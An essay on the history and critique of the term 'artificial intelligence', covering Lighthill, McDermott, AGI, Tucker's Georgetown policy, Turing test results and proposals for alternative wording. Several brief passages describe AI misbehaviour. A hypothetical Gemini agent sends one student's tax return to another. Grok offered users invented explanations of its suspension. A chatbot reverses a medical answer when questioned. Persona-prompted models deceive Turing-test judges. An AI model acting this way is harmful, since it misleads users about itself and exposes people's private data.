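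Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose. Some of it was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in particular jobs such as reading handwriting, translating documents or working out a chemical's structure from laboratory measurements. Other researchers used computers to study the central nervous system by, for example, comparing models of parts of the brain with experiments. He thought both aims were clear and both had produced respectable work, but that automation was closer to control engineering, and brain modelling to psychology and neurobiology, than they were to each other. Both groups used terms such as "pattern recognition" and "learning", though a machine that reads typed letters for an office need not recognize them the way a brain does. He warned that the shared vocabulary might exaggerate the overlap between the two fields, a mistake known as the jingle fallacy.

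Lighthill called the rest of the field "building robots". He used "robot" broadly, for any device or program that mimics some human functions without doing a useful job, including programs that play chess or stack imaginary blocks. Supporters said this work was a bridge between automation and brain research because it produced ideas for both. Lighthill judged that the bridge was not succeeding. Programs worked only when their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem, and general methods failed because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. In chess, a player has roughly thirty legal moves at each turn, so a program that examines every sequence of two moves must consider about 900, and one that examines every sequence of eight must consider about 656 billion.

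Some researchers told Lighthill that a recent program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had restored their confidence. It could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carrying out commands and querying ambiguous ones. Lighthill admired it, but pointed out that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider world.

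Lighthill never asked anyone to stop saying "artificial intelligence", but he argued that the whole case for a coherent field depended on the bridge between automation and brain research. Without it, the two would warrant "completely separate treatment" in funding and university departments. A research council that took this view could fund machine translation and models of the visual system, but it would not need a budget called "artificial intelligence". He predicted that the field would split over the next twenty-five years, as each part formed closer ties to the subject it was applied to.

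The council printed Lighthill's survey with comments by other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* volume (1973). One of them, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, considered "artificial intelligence" a pernicious label for a very mixed set of activities. He suggested that people would do well to forget it, because it did not refer to anything definite enough for a funder to have a policy on. Lighthill had left this conclusion about the name unstated. Another commentator, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, used the name "cognitive science" for the study of the mind that he hoped would benefit from this research. Historians usually credit him with coining the term.

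### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, objected that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main scientific work, which he described as studying "the structure of information and the structure of problem solving processes" independently of any application and of how brains do it. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. A chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors, and people and machines both have to pick out the relevant part of what they know and divide hard problems into easier ones.

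The two men also disagreed about an aircraft landing system. Lighthill had praised it as an example of what conventional engineering could do without AI, since it landed large aircraft better than human pilots and its certifiers required a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that the system received radio signals giving its exact position and had a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a machine would have to find the strip by sight, distinguish it from a road and notice any cows. A list of capabilities could describe both machines as able to "land an aircraft", so readers learn little from the name of a capability unless the list also gives the conditions in which the machine has it.

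McCarthy was right that Lighthill's categories partly determined his conclusion. Lighthill defined robot building as work with no useful purpose of its own, then judged it by what it contributed to the other two subjects. But a field can have a distinct question without making progress on it, and McCarthy admitted that AI had been "only moderately successful". He complained that many researchers wrote papers announcing that a computer had done something new, without explaining how. He also conceded that most of the ideas other fields had borrowed from AI were not specific to it.

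Chess later provided mixed evidence for his view. He had expected that programs would need to recognize patterns and "chess ideas", not just search better, to reach master level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while evaluating 200 million positions a second. It looked ahead as human players do, but examined far more positions than a human could, so the best method depended considerably on the solver as well as the problem.

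### Programs named after what they were meant to do

Other names in the field could also mislead. In 1976 the American AI researcher Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a comic attack on his colleagues' habits. In a summary of the paper, Ireson-Paine says that McDermott admitted to the same mistakes and wanted more discipline so that the field would remain credible.

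One of those mistakes was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds the programmer what a part of a program is for. The program runs the same way whatever the name is. McDermott objected to researchers who called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes him as saying that such a researcher is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

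He applied the same test to stored knowledge. Programs of the time often represented facts as a network of labelled points, and one might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second point G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends replacing all the suggestive names this way. An observer then has to judge the program by what it does with the symbols. If the program also holds the rule that any G1073 can change, it can still deduce that happiness can change, and the renaming makes clear that it has shown only this one deduction.

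McDermott also wanted names that described how a program worked. Newell and Simon usually preferred sober terms, but they had called one of their programs the General Problem Solver. It compared its current position with its goal and chose actions that would reduce the difference. McDermott said the grand name had caused needless excitement and "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better. McCarthy had made a related complaint in his reply to Lighthill, asking the inventors of general methods to express their hopes more cautiously.

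McDermott's argument gives only limited support to replacing "intelligence" with the names of specific capabilities, because "understand" already names a more specific capability and can still overstate what a program does. Mitchell makes the same point about the tests researchers use to compare AI systems, which they often name after the skill they hope to measure. Neutral labels like G0034 are also impractical for everyday use, since nobody could maintain a large program whose parts all had such names. McDermott offered them as a check on researchers' claims, and he went on calling his field artificial intelligence.

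### Why researchers used other names

In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These programs could do well on narrow problems, such as diagnosing certain infections, but failed badly outside them. For example, a program for diagnosing human diseases might conclude that a tree losing its leaves had leprosy. Sales slumped late in the decade, and funding and interest fell in what people called an "AI winter". According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the term came from a public debate at the American AI association's 1984 annual meeting, before the slump.

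*Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that groups inside companies could no longer expect the name "AI" to win them resources, and that some continued their work under other names. In the 1990s, software companies sold the same basic idea, automating a process by applying coded rules, as "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999.

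In Britain, the government's Alvey programme of 1983 restored much of the funding lost after Lighthill's survey, but under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that this name was used to avoid embarrassment, since the government had officially cancelled artificial intelligence. In 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged its AI department with computer science and cognitive science to form a Division of Informatics. This is a less clear case of avoiding the name, because "informatics" had to cover all three subjects and the university continued to offer degrees in AI.

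In October 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and reporters treated the race as a recovery for AI. *Winning car needs no driver* (Boyd, 2005) quoted Alan Mackworth, president of the American AI association, as saying that people had been embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers. In *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005), John Markoff of the *New York Times* wrote that some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of seeming "wild-eyed dreamers". By then, the embarrassment was starting to fade and the name was already coming back into use. Markoff later reported in *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite* that Stanford's AI laboratory, whose researchers built the winning car, had reopened in 2004.

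This testimony shows that some people avoided the name, but not how many did. A narrower term did not always help, because people could become suspicious of that term too if the technology disappointed them. In 2007 *The Economist* quoted an entrepreneur who said that investors disliked the term "voice recognition" because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of products that had not lived up to their promises.

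Some narrow names were not substitutes for "AI". The column in Communications of the ACM cites historical research showing that many people who studied pattern recognition and machine learning (programs that improve through exposure to data) had worked in a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools. By the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped neural networks, the successors of the Dartmouth proposal's neuron nets, so researchers who worked on them had little reason to call their work AI.

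The American defence research agency counted its speech recognition programme of the 1970s as AI, but IBM did not think of its own speech group that way. IBM's researchers wrote few rules about language and instead used a large collection of text, including 100 million words from the company's antitrust cases, to estimate which word was likely to follow another. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. A few years later the group had similar success applying statistical methods to translation.

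That result counts against one of Lighthill's main arguments. He had concluded from the research of his time that success depended on putting detailed knowledge of the subject into the program, which was partly why he expected the field to split by application. IBM did better with less expert knowledge and more data, and similar methods worked for two of the tasks he had listed separately.

### Naming the general goal again

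Some researchers kept the name "artificial intelligence" but gave up the field's original aim. MIT Technology Review's *AI Reboots* (2002) observed that the term had once meant robots that think like people and now meant software for rejecting junk e-mail. Philip Agre, an AI researcher in Los Angeles, approved of the change. He thought the field's interest in consciousness made its members promise too much. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, complained that researchers now preferred marketable applications to machines that could understand stories. The philosopher Vincent Müller called the new approach "technical AI" in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007). He described it as highly successful at solving certain kinds of technical problem, but thought it might be too modest because it no longer aimed to produce complete intelligent agents.

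Nils Nilsson, who had led work on one of the first mobile robots, made a similar complaint in "Eye on the Prize" in 1995. He said the field had moved from programs with general problem-solving ability to "performance programs", each competent in one speciality. He wanted to keep the specialized programs, and suggested that a general program could use them as tools, as people do. Ten years later he proposed an employment test, which would measure progress by the proportion of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He thought researchers should work towards it by building one kind of system that could be taught many jobs, instead of a separate system for each.

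McCarthy objected to how people had come to use his own term. In "From Here to Human-Level AI" he wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many people to redefine AI in ways that ruled out human-level AI. They were settling for problems in which a person had decided in advance which facts could matter. Chess is such a problem, because nothing outside the board affects which moves are legal. Planning a journey is not, because a strike, a storm or a lost passport could matter, and nobody can list all such facts beforehand.

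In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about this older goal and needed a name for it. They considered the title "Real AI" but worried that it would insult everyone else in the field. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but it had not caught on. Goertzel and his colleagues held a workshop on AGI in 2006, the book appeared as "Artificial General Intelligence" in 2007, and a regular conference began in 2008.

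In June 2007 Goertzel published *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, in which he explained why he doubted it. The word "AI" would no longer have expressed his question clearly, because Google had hired many people with doctorates in AI and was obviously working on it. "General" here refers to the range of tasks that one system can do, whereas in Spearman's g it refers to differences between people. The term "AGI" has remained contested, but in the 2000s readers could at least tell from it that the author did not mean software with a single narrow use, such as a junk-mail filter.

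### Did the narrow names cause the neglect?

The dates make it hard to blame the narrow names for the neglect of general systems. Lighthill reported in 1972 that researchers were already losing confidence in general methods, and most of the renaming came more than a decade later. People who lived through the change usually gave other reasons for it. David Waltz, who was president of a corporate research institute, told MIT Technology Review that researchers had become frustrated by their lack of progress on the scientific questions, while other people had begun to expect something useful. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, blamed the pressure since the 1980s to get software products to market, whether or not they illustrated any interesting principle of intelligence.

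Researchers who kept the name did not always keep the goal either. Minsky's complaint about saleable applications and McCarthy's about redefinition were both directed at people who still said they were doing AI. Some work on broad abilities continued. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent the whole period building Cyc, a program intended to have common sense. By 2002 his team had entered 1.37 million facts and concepts by hand.

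The names may still have made the neglect worse. An issue of the journal *Daedalus* called *Artificial Intelligence* credits the term with helping to create a self-conscious community of researchers, even though its implicit claims provoked critics. Such a community can organize conferences, referee papers and train students, which is harder to do for a goal that has no name. After the slump, researchers dispersed from two general AI conferences to about a dozen specialized ones in areas such as robots or computer vision. A student who wanted to combine vision, language and planning in one system would have had fewer obvious places to present the work. But the specialized conferences also reflected how much researchers in each area had learned, and nobody has compared similar groups that differed only in name.

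Neural networks are the strongest evidence that researchers can do broad work under a narrow name. Geoffrey Hinton and others revived them from the mid-1980s, largely outside the leading AI laboratories, and until recently people more often called the result machine learning than AI. One early success, a system that read handwritten digits, went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Researchers later used the same basic approach for images, speech and text, and most systems that companies now sell as AI depend on it.

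## The Georgetown Privacy Center's decision to stop saying "AI"

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, a research and advocacy group in Washington, said it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work on the harms of digital technologies. Its executive director, Emily Tucker, announced the decision in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022), an essay published on the Center's Medium page and republished by Tech Policy Press. Tucker called the change a creative practice, not a new taboo, and offered the Center's guidelines to anyone who wanted to join in.

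McDermott had wanted plainer names so that AI researchers would stop fooling themselves. Tucker was concerned about people outside the field, such as someone whose unemployment claim depends on whether a program matches her face to a photograph.

### Companies, the public and the word

Tucker's argument starts with marketing. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified photographs much more accurately than its rivals. Tucker quotes Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, who wrote that companies then "(re)branded machine learning and other data-dependent approaches as AI" and promoted them for nearly any purpose. In Tucker's view, these products were new because companies were applying far more processing power to huge collections of data, not because of a scientific discovery. She says companies could gather this data because governments had not stopped them, and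 that governments were eager for the surveillance powers the companies were selling.

The renaming did happen, but the companies were also returning an old subject to its original name, since the Dartmouth proposal had included neural networks.

Tucker next considered how the public understands the name "AI", using research by the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how people think about social issues. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reported on 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public about policing, child welfare and health care. Tucker sorted most of the misconceptions found in the interviews into two groups: people do not know what AI is, and they assume that it is smarter than they are.

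The interviews support the first of these well. People tended to use "AI" for any impressive new device, such as a Fitbit watch or a glucose monitor, but seldom thought of Google's search engine or the algorithms that choose what they see on social media. They talked about the data that goes in and the answer that comes out, but had little idea that someone had designed the steps between. Many treated prediction as a kind of fortune-telling.

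The evidence is more mixed on whether people think AI is smarter than they are. Interviewees who took intelligence to mean stored information ranked computers above people, because the internet holds more than anyone can remember. When they took it to mean creativity and feeling, they ranked people higher, and one said that a robot caring for children was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". Another finding better supports Tucker's worry about deference. Even interviewees who knew that AI makes mistakes attributed them to glitches, and remained convinced that it was more accurate and less biased than people.

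Tucker concludes that, whatever scientists once hoped to achieve under the name, "artificial intelligence" now serves in ordinary speech mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Unlike Jensen, who complained that "intelligence" did not refer to anything definite, Tucker objects to the phrase's effect on people who hear it, and an agreed definition would not resolve that objection.

The interviews cannot show that the phrase causes the confusion, because no comparison group discussed the same systems under another name. A more specific name might not help much either. The belief in fortune-telling was about predictive algorithms, and a person who hears that the police use a "predictive algorithm" may imagine a psychic as readily as one who hears "AI". Conklin and colleagues did not recommend dropping the term. They advised advocates to explain what they mean by "AI", to give both familiar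 and new examples, and to compare prediction to a weather forecast. They also suggested starting with the social problem, such as discrimination in policing, and introducing the technology afterwards.

The FrameWorks Institute has kept the term "AI" since then, including in the title of its toolkit for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) says that generative AI, which produces text and images, now gets more attention, but people often still do not realize how much harm comes from the predictive and scoring systems that public bodies use. Tucker and FrameWorks agreed about the misunderstanding but chose different remedies, and the 2021 interviews do not show which works better.

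### Turing's replacement question

Tucker presented her decision as a reply to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a computer from a person.

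Tucker thinks Turing considered the old question worthless and hoped for a time when people would find it hard even to ask. According to her, he did not offer the new question as a guide to the old one or say that they were versions of each other. He predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Tucker believes this has come true, more because of marketing than science. Journalists and scholars now routinely write that machines judge, interpret, decide and learn.

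Turing's paper mostly does not support her reading. He did call the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he introduced the new question as "closely related" to it and later called the new one "the more accurate form of the question". He also wrote that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", because people would disagree about whether the substitution was a good one, and he answered objections to the idea that machines can think. He predicted that usage would shift but did not say that he would welcome the change.

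Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think for a reason close to those others have given for dropping "intelligence". He argued that if the meaning of "think" depends on common usage, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He therefore asked how a machine would perform under stated conditions. Chalmers's method of elimination is similar.

Unlike Boring, who defined intelligence as what the tests test, Turing did not define thinking as success in the game. He accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose, because what it did was so unlike human thought. A man pretending to be a computer would also lose, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away.

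So Tucker's opponent, Alan Turing, had made a proposal rather like her own. But they differ about the question of whether machines think. She thinks that asking it also makes people ask what it means for human beings to think, and she wants to protect their freedom to ask it. She opposes the Turing test with a "Baldwin Test", named after the novelist James Baldwin, who wrote that he had only learned to imitate English and had never tried to make it express his own experience.

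### Whether a computer can pass for a person

Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Tucker wrote in 2022 that there was no sign of a computer that people "reliably mistake" for a human being, which she said Turing had predicted. But Turing had set a lower bar, since interrogators only had to be wrong three times in ten.

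In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported two randomized experiments that closely followed Turing's design. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* describes the method. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then had to choose which was the human. The hundreds of participants were students at the University of California San Diego or other volunteers, and the researchers fixed their methods in advance. They tested three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions. They told GPT-4.5 and Llama to play a young, introverted person who spends a lot of time online.

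| Program | Judges who took it for the human | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the persona | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 and Llama both far exceeded Turing's threshold, and judges chose GPT-4.5 more often than they chose the real person. PNAS published the study in May 2026, and Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test. Tucker's premise had begun to fail earlier, with GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year after her announcement. In a simpler test, in which each judge talked to a single partner, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time.

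These results depend on the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish. The researchers expected Finnish judges to catch the program more often than Americans did, because models learn from much less Finnish text, but the program passed. The article also mentions a test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing, and notes that some other versions of the Turing test have had different results. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 short tests on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and estimating colours.

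Passing the test also shows little about a system's other abilities. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can translate a letter or write a working program and ELIZA can do neither. Tucker could therefore accept the figures and still deny that GPT-4.5 is intelligent. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) agrees that machines can now pass. It defends Turing against the charge that the test encourages people to build deceptive machines, and attributes most of the common criticisms to a later reinterpretation of the test by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA.

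Tucker's argument about accountability does not depend on the premise that no computer can pass for a person. If a state agency wrongly refuses someone's claim after a face match, the agency and its supplier are answerable whether the software is crude or advanced, just as a drug company is answerable even for a drug that works. A program that can pass for human arguably gives people more reason to ask who built it. A year later, Tucker herself opened *Our Future Inside The Fifth Column* (2023) by asking why a technology executive might want to build an algorithm that can dupe people into treating it as human.

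Other parts of the 2022 essay depend more on what computers can do. Tucker wrote that people risk losing control over their lives because of corporate greed and political control, not because computers could yet do anything similar to human intelligence. She associated the danger of a superintelligent machine with speculative fiction. As systems become more capable, it becomes less safe to dismiss that danger, and the objection that "AI" overstates what the software can do becomes weaker.

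### Four rules for writing without the word

Tucker gave the Center's staff four rules, each with an example:

- Say as specifically as possible what the technology is and how it works. Instead of writing that face recognition uses artificial intelligence, a writer might say that companies use massive data sets to train algorithms to match images of faces. If a full explanation would interrupt the argument or is beyond the writer's expertise, the writer should point readers to another source.
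- Say what companies or governments have kept secret. Instead of "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions", a writer might say that employers use software whose sellers advertise it as able to label emotions from photographs and video, and that nobody outside knows how because the sellers call this a trade secret.
- Name the companies. Instead of writing that states use AI to check the identity of people who apply for unemployment benefits, a writer might say that states have contracts with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching algorithm, Rekognition.
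- Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology. "Machine training", for example, sounds like something a person does with a machine, whereas "machine learning" sounds like something the machine does alone.

The rules make text longer. Tucker's eight-word sentence about emotions becomes two sentences totaling forty-four words, but most of the added words are informative. Readers learn from "advertised as" that the software may not work. A worker who learns that the method is a trade secret knows what to demand from her employer, and someone whose application for benefits fails learns the names of two companies to complain about.

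"Machine training" is the least convincing of the examples. People also train apprentices and dogs, and both learn, so the new phrase may give readers much the same impression as the old one.

Tucker's examples all have a narrow purpose, such as matching faces. Georgetown itself provides a harder case. The university announced in *Generative AI at Georgetown* in 2026 that it would give staff and then students access to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for research, teaching and administrative work. Suppose a financial aid officer uses Gemini as an agent, giving it a goal and letting it take a series of actions without her approving each one. She asks it to find incomplete applications and remind the applicants. It does so, but attaches one student's tax return to another student's reminder.

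Naming the companies works well here because it directs the student's complaint to Google, which built the system, and to Georgetown, which chose it. Pointing out what is secret helps too. A writer who followed Tucker's rule would say that the university promised safeguards to keep its data from being used to train AI models but did not specify the measures, as The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown to offer generative AI tools to students, faculty* (2026) reports.

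Secrecy is only one reason people don't understand Gemini. Turing wanted his game to allow machines that work even though their builders, having used a "largely experimental" method, cannot satisfactorily describe how. Large neural networks are often like this. Google could publish every number in Gemini's network and its engineers might still be unable to explain why it picked that attachment. Tucker's rule covers only the obstacles that companies and governments create, so a writer would have to add that the builders do not fully understand the system either.

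A useful explanation of how the technology works is also harder to write. A writer could explain that Google trained a network on a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations, trained it further to follow instructions, and connected it to software that carries out the commands it writes. That description applies equally when Gemini drafts a poem, checks a budget or emails a student, whereas a description of how a program matches faces tells the reader most of what the program is for. The officer needs to know how often Gemini attaches the right file when it handles hundreds, and none of the four rules requires a writer to find out.

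Tucker's rule about agency causes the most trouble. No engineer at Google sent the tax return, and writing that the officer sent it suggests that she chose to. It is accurate to write that she used Google's program to send reminders and the program attached the wrong file, but a strict reading of the rule forbids this because the program is the subject of the verb. Yet saying that a car's brakes failed does not excuse the company that made them, and the student's case against Google and Georgetown would depend on an exact account of what the program did without being asked. The rule makes better sense as a rule about responsibility, which leaves writers free to describe what the software did.

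### The Center's practice since 2022

The Center applied its policy in Georgetown Law's *Launch Event* (2023), a page for the Center's project on automation in the criminal legal system. The page refers to predictive policing, face recognition and risk assessments, and describes police, judges and prosecutors as using them, as the rule about agency requires. But Tucker's 2022 list of mental activities that people wrongly ascribe to machines included both "predicting" and "recognizing". The established names of specific technologies contain the same kind of metaphor as "artificial intelligence", and a writer who avoided them all would be hard to follow.

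*Artifice and Intelligence*, a post on The Taper, a University of Virginia library blog, called the proposal a "smart and compelling argument". Georgetown University did not follow the proposal in its message about Gemini, which uses "Artificial Intelligence" and "generative AI" throughout its opening. The Digital Government Hub, an online resource library, files Tucker's essay under "Automation + AI", where readers looking for criticism of AI are most likely to find it.

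## Calling AI "automation", and experiments on whether the wording matters

Under Tucker's rules, writers come up with a new description for each technology. Other critics of the term "artificial intelligence" wanted a replacement short enough for a headline, and some advocacy and policy groups have since suggested keeping the term and changing the verbs used with it. Both proposals are based on the assumption that wording affects how people judge a system, and researchers can test that assumption.

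### From SALAMI to "probabilistic automation"

In November 2019 Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian internet entrepreneur, proposed replacing the term "AI" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. He thought the old name was biased, because the question of whether an artificial intelligence could have feelings sounds deep but would sound absurd if asked about a salami.

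When Quintarelli shared the idea on an Italian mailing list, a subscriber who signed himself Giacomo (2019) liked the acronym but not the words it stood for. He wrote that "learning" was still too anthropomorphic, meaning that it describes a machine as if it had a human mental life. He suggested "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences" instead. But people also aim and make inferences, so his version has the same problem.

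An obvious objection to SALAMI is that it argues by ridicule. Asking whether a SALAMI has feelings sounds silly because salami is a sausage, not because of anything in the software. If the brain were called a Mass of Electrically Active Tissue, asking whether MEAT has feelings would sound silly too, even though the answer is yes. Defenders can reply that the joke helps break the habit of drawing conclusions from a name by reminding people that they do it. But McDermott's G0034 did that without suggesting an answer, as SALAMI does.

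Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, made a more limited complaint in 2021. Slashdot's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* quotes him as saying that people talk as if "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" were driving technological progress and competing with humans. "We don't have that", he said. His objection depends on what computers could do at the time, so it would weaken if they came closer to intelligent thought.

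The science fiction writer Ted Chiang recommended "applied statistics". David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, objects that Chiang's term and SALAMI fit only machine learning and leave out older programs that follow rules written by people. He would rather bring back "cybernetics", the name McCarthy had been trying to avoid. It covers any device that regulates something, such as a thermostat. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without any concept of heat, so nobody needs to ask whether it thinks. But cybernetics also covers animals, so it is even broader than the term Gunkel wants to replace and tells a reader less about what a given program can do.

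The linguist Emily Bender has been the most persistent advocate of new names. She has encouraged people to say SALAMI, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna propose mocking substitutes of their own. She also helped to introduce a sober one, "probabilistic automation", in a paper with Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024). *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* argues that discussions become clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. It calls the systems in its study "probabilistic" because all of them supposedly rely on statistical analysis of large datasets. An advantage of "automation" over "intelligence" is that people who hear it are more likely to ask what is being automated.

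### Does "AI" refer to one kind of thing?

Bender mainly argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her 2026 encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, she lists programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same person and generate text. She argues that calling them all "AI" suggests that one technology does all these things, and that anything that could do them all would seem to learn as flexibly as a person. But she writes that they are separate systems, each "purpose-built" even if some have similar components.

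That is true of the programs for proteins and faces, but it doesn't describe the large language models on her list well. The same model can translate a contract, write a computer program and summarize a medical article, and nobody built a separate system for each job.

Bender distinguishes three things that researchers mean when they call a system general. It may work on new examples of the task it was trained for. The same type of algorithm may work for many tasks, with separate training for each. Or a single system may learn as flexibly as people do, an aim she considers misguided. Language models do more than the second description allows, whether or not they come near the third. Bender replies that high scores on a finite set of test questions do not establish a capability such as reasoning unless someone can explain how the system gets its answers. This raises a fair question about construct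 validity, but it does not support the claim about separate systems, because a single model can translate and program even if it does not reason.

Bender's newsletter post *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025) gives a practical reason for scientists to avoid the term "AI". She compares a news story from that spring about a professor at her university, who was using "AI" to help people adjust their hearing aids, with others about DOGE, Elon Musk's government efficiency team. The professor's method was apparently statistical modelling of sounds, settings and users' feedback. DOGE was using AI-generated code at the Department of Veterans Affairs and planning to rewrite the Social Security Administration's software in months, although an earlier plan had allowed five years. Readers who learn that "AI" helps with hearing aids may find it more plausible that "AI" can also run government services.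 Bender therefore asks scientists to name the method they use, especially when they talk to journalists.

This advice is sound even for those who reject her larger claim. "Statistical modelling of hearing-aid settings" is longer than "AI", but it describes what the professor did.

### Keeping the noun and changing the verbs

A writer can drop "AI" and still describe a machine as if it were a person, as in "the statistical model understood her complaint". A writer can also keep "AI" and avoid the human verb, as in "the AI system sorted her complaint under billing". Tucker wanted to change both the noun and the verbs, while two sets of recommendations from 2026 are mainly about the verbs.

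The first came in January from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, still use "generative AI" but ask people to stop saying that it thinks, feels or understands. They want people to treat chatbots as products, so that companies are liable for the harm their chatbots cause. Instead of "The chatbot changed its mind", they recommend "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs."

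One of their examples shows how verbs normally used for people can mislead. After the social network X briefly suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok, users asked Grok why. It gave different people different explanations, and Musk then wrote that it did not know why it had been suspended. People who think a chatbot reflects on its conduct may mistake an invented explanation for evidence of what happened.

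However, their replacement sentence loses information. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, then reverses its answer when she questions it. Calling these answers "inconsistent outputs" omits that the second contradicted the first and that her question prompted it. "The chatbot reversed its answer when she questioned it" includes both facts without attributing a mind to the machine. The rule is also hard to follow. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji themselves call chatbots' outputs "sycophantic", a word that describes a flatterer.

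Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (May 2026) is written for people who draft laws and government contracts. It recommends using verbs for operations that someone can specify and check, such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and reserving "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. If a program gives a benefits claim a fraud score of 82 and the agency stops the payments, the program scored the claim and the agency decided to stop paying. This holds even if no official looked at the case, because the agency chose to let the score stop payments automatically.

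The think tank's example from procurement is a system that must "see an apple". A buyer would do better to specify the image conditions, the required performance and the number of errors it will tolerate. Most of the improvement comes from these added conditions, because a contract that only said "detect an apple" would be no easier to enforce than one that said "see an apple".

Brookings acknowledges that some of the human-sounding terms began as technical ones. An "agent" in early AI research was a system that selects actions to do well on some measure, and "memory" was stored data. Brookings is concerned about what happens when lawmakers and marketers use these terms.

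### Ten names for the same kind of system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the term alone makes a difference. In their first experiment, 397 adults, most of them in Britain, each rated statements about one of ten terms from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers did not describe any particular system.

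"Artificial intelligence" was the term people most associated with human qualities such as intentions and beliefs, with an average rating of 2.39, compared with 1.82 for "automated system" and 1.65 for "computer". Even 2.39 is below the midpoint of the scale, so people on the whole rejected the idea that AI has these qualities. They rated AI as more capable than an "automated system" (4.01 to 3.71), but slightly less capable than a "computer" (4.23) or "computer program" (4.10).

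The participants then compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. None of the other nine terms led to significantly different ratings from "artificial intelligence". The task mattered far more than the term, and people rated machines about 1.7 points lower on a five-point scale for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suggest that asking for a comparison with humans may have hidden an effect of the terms, because participants may have thought of every system simply as "not a human".

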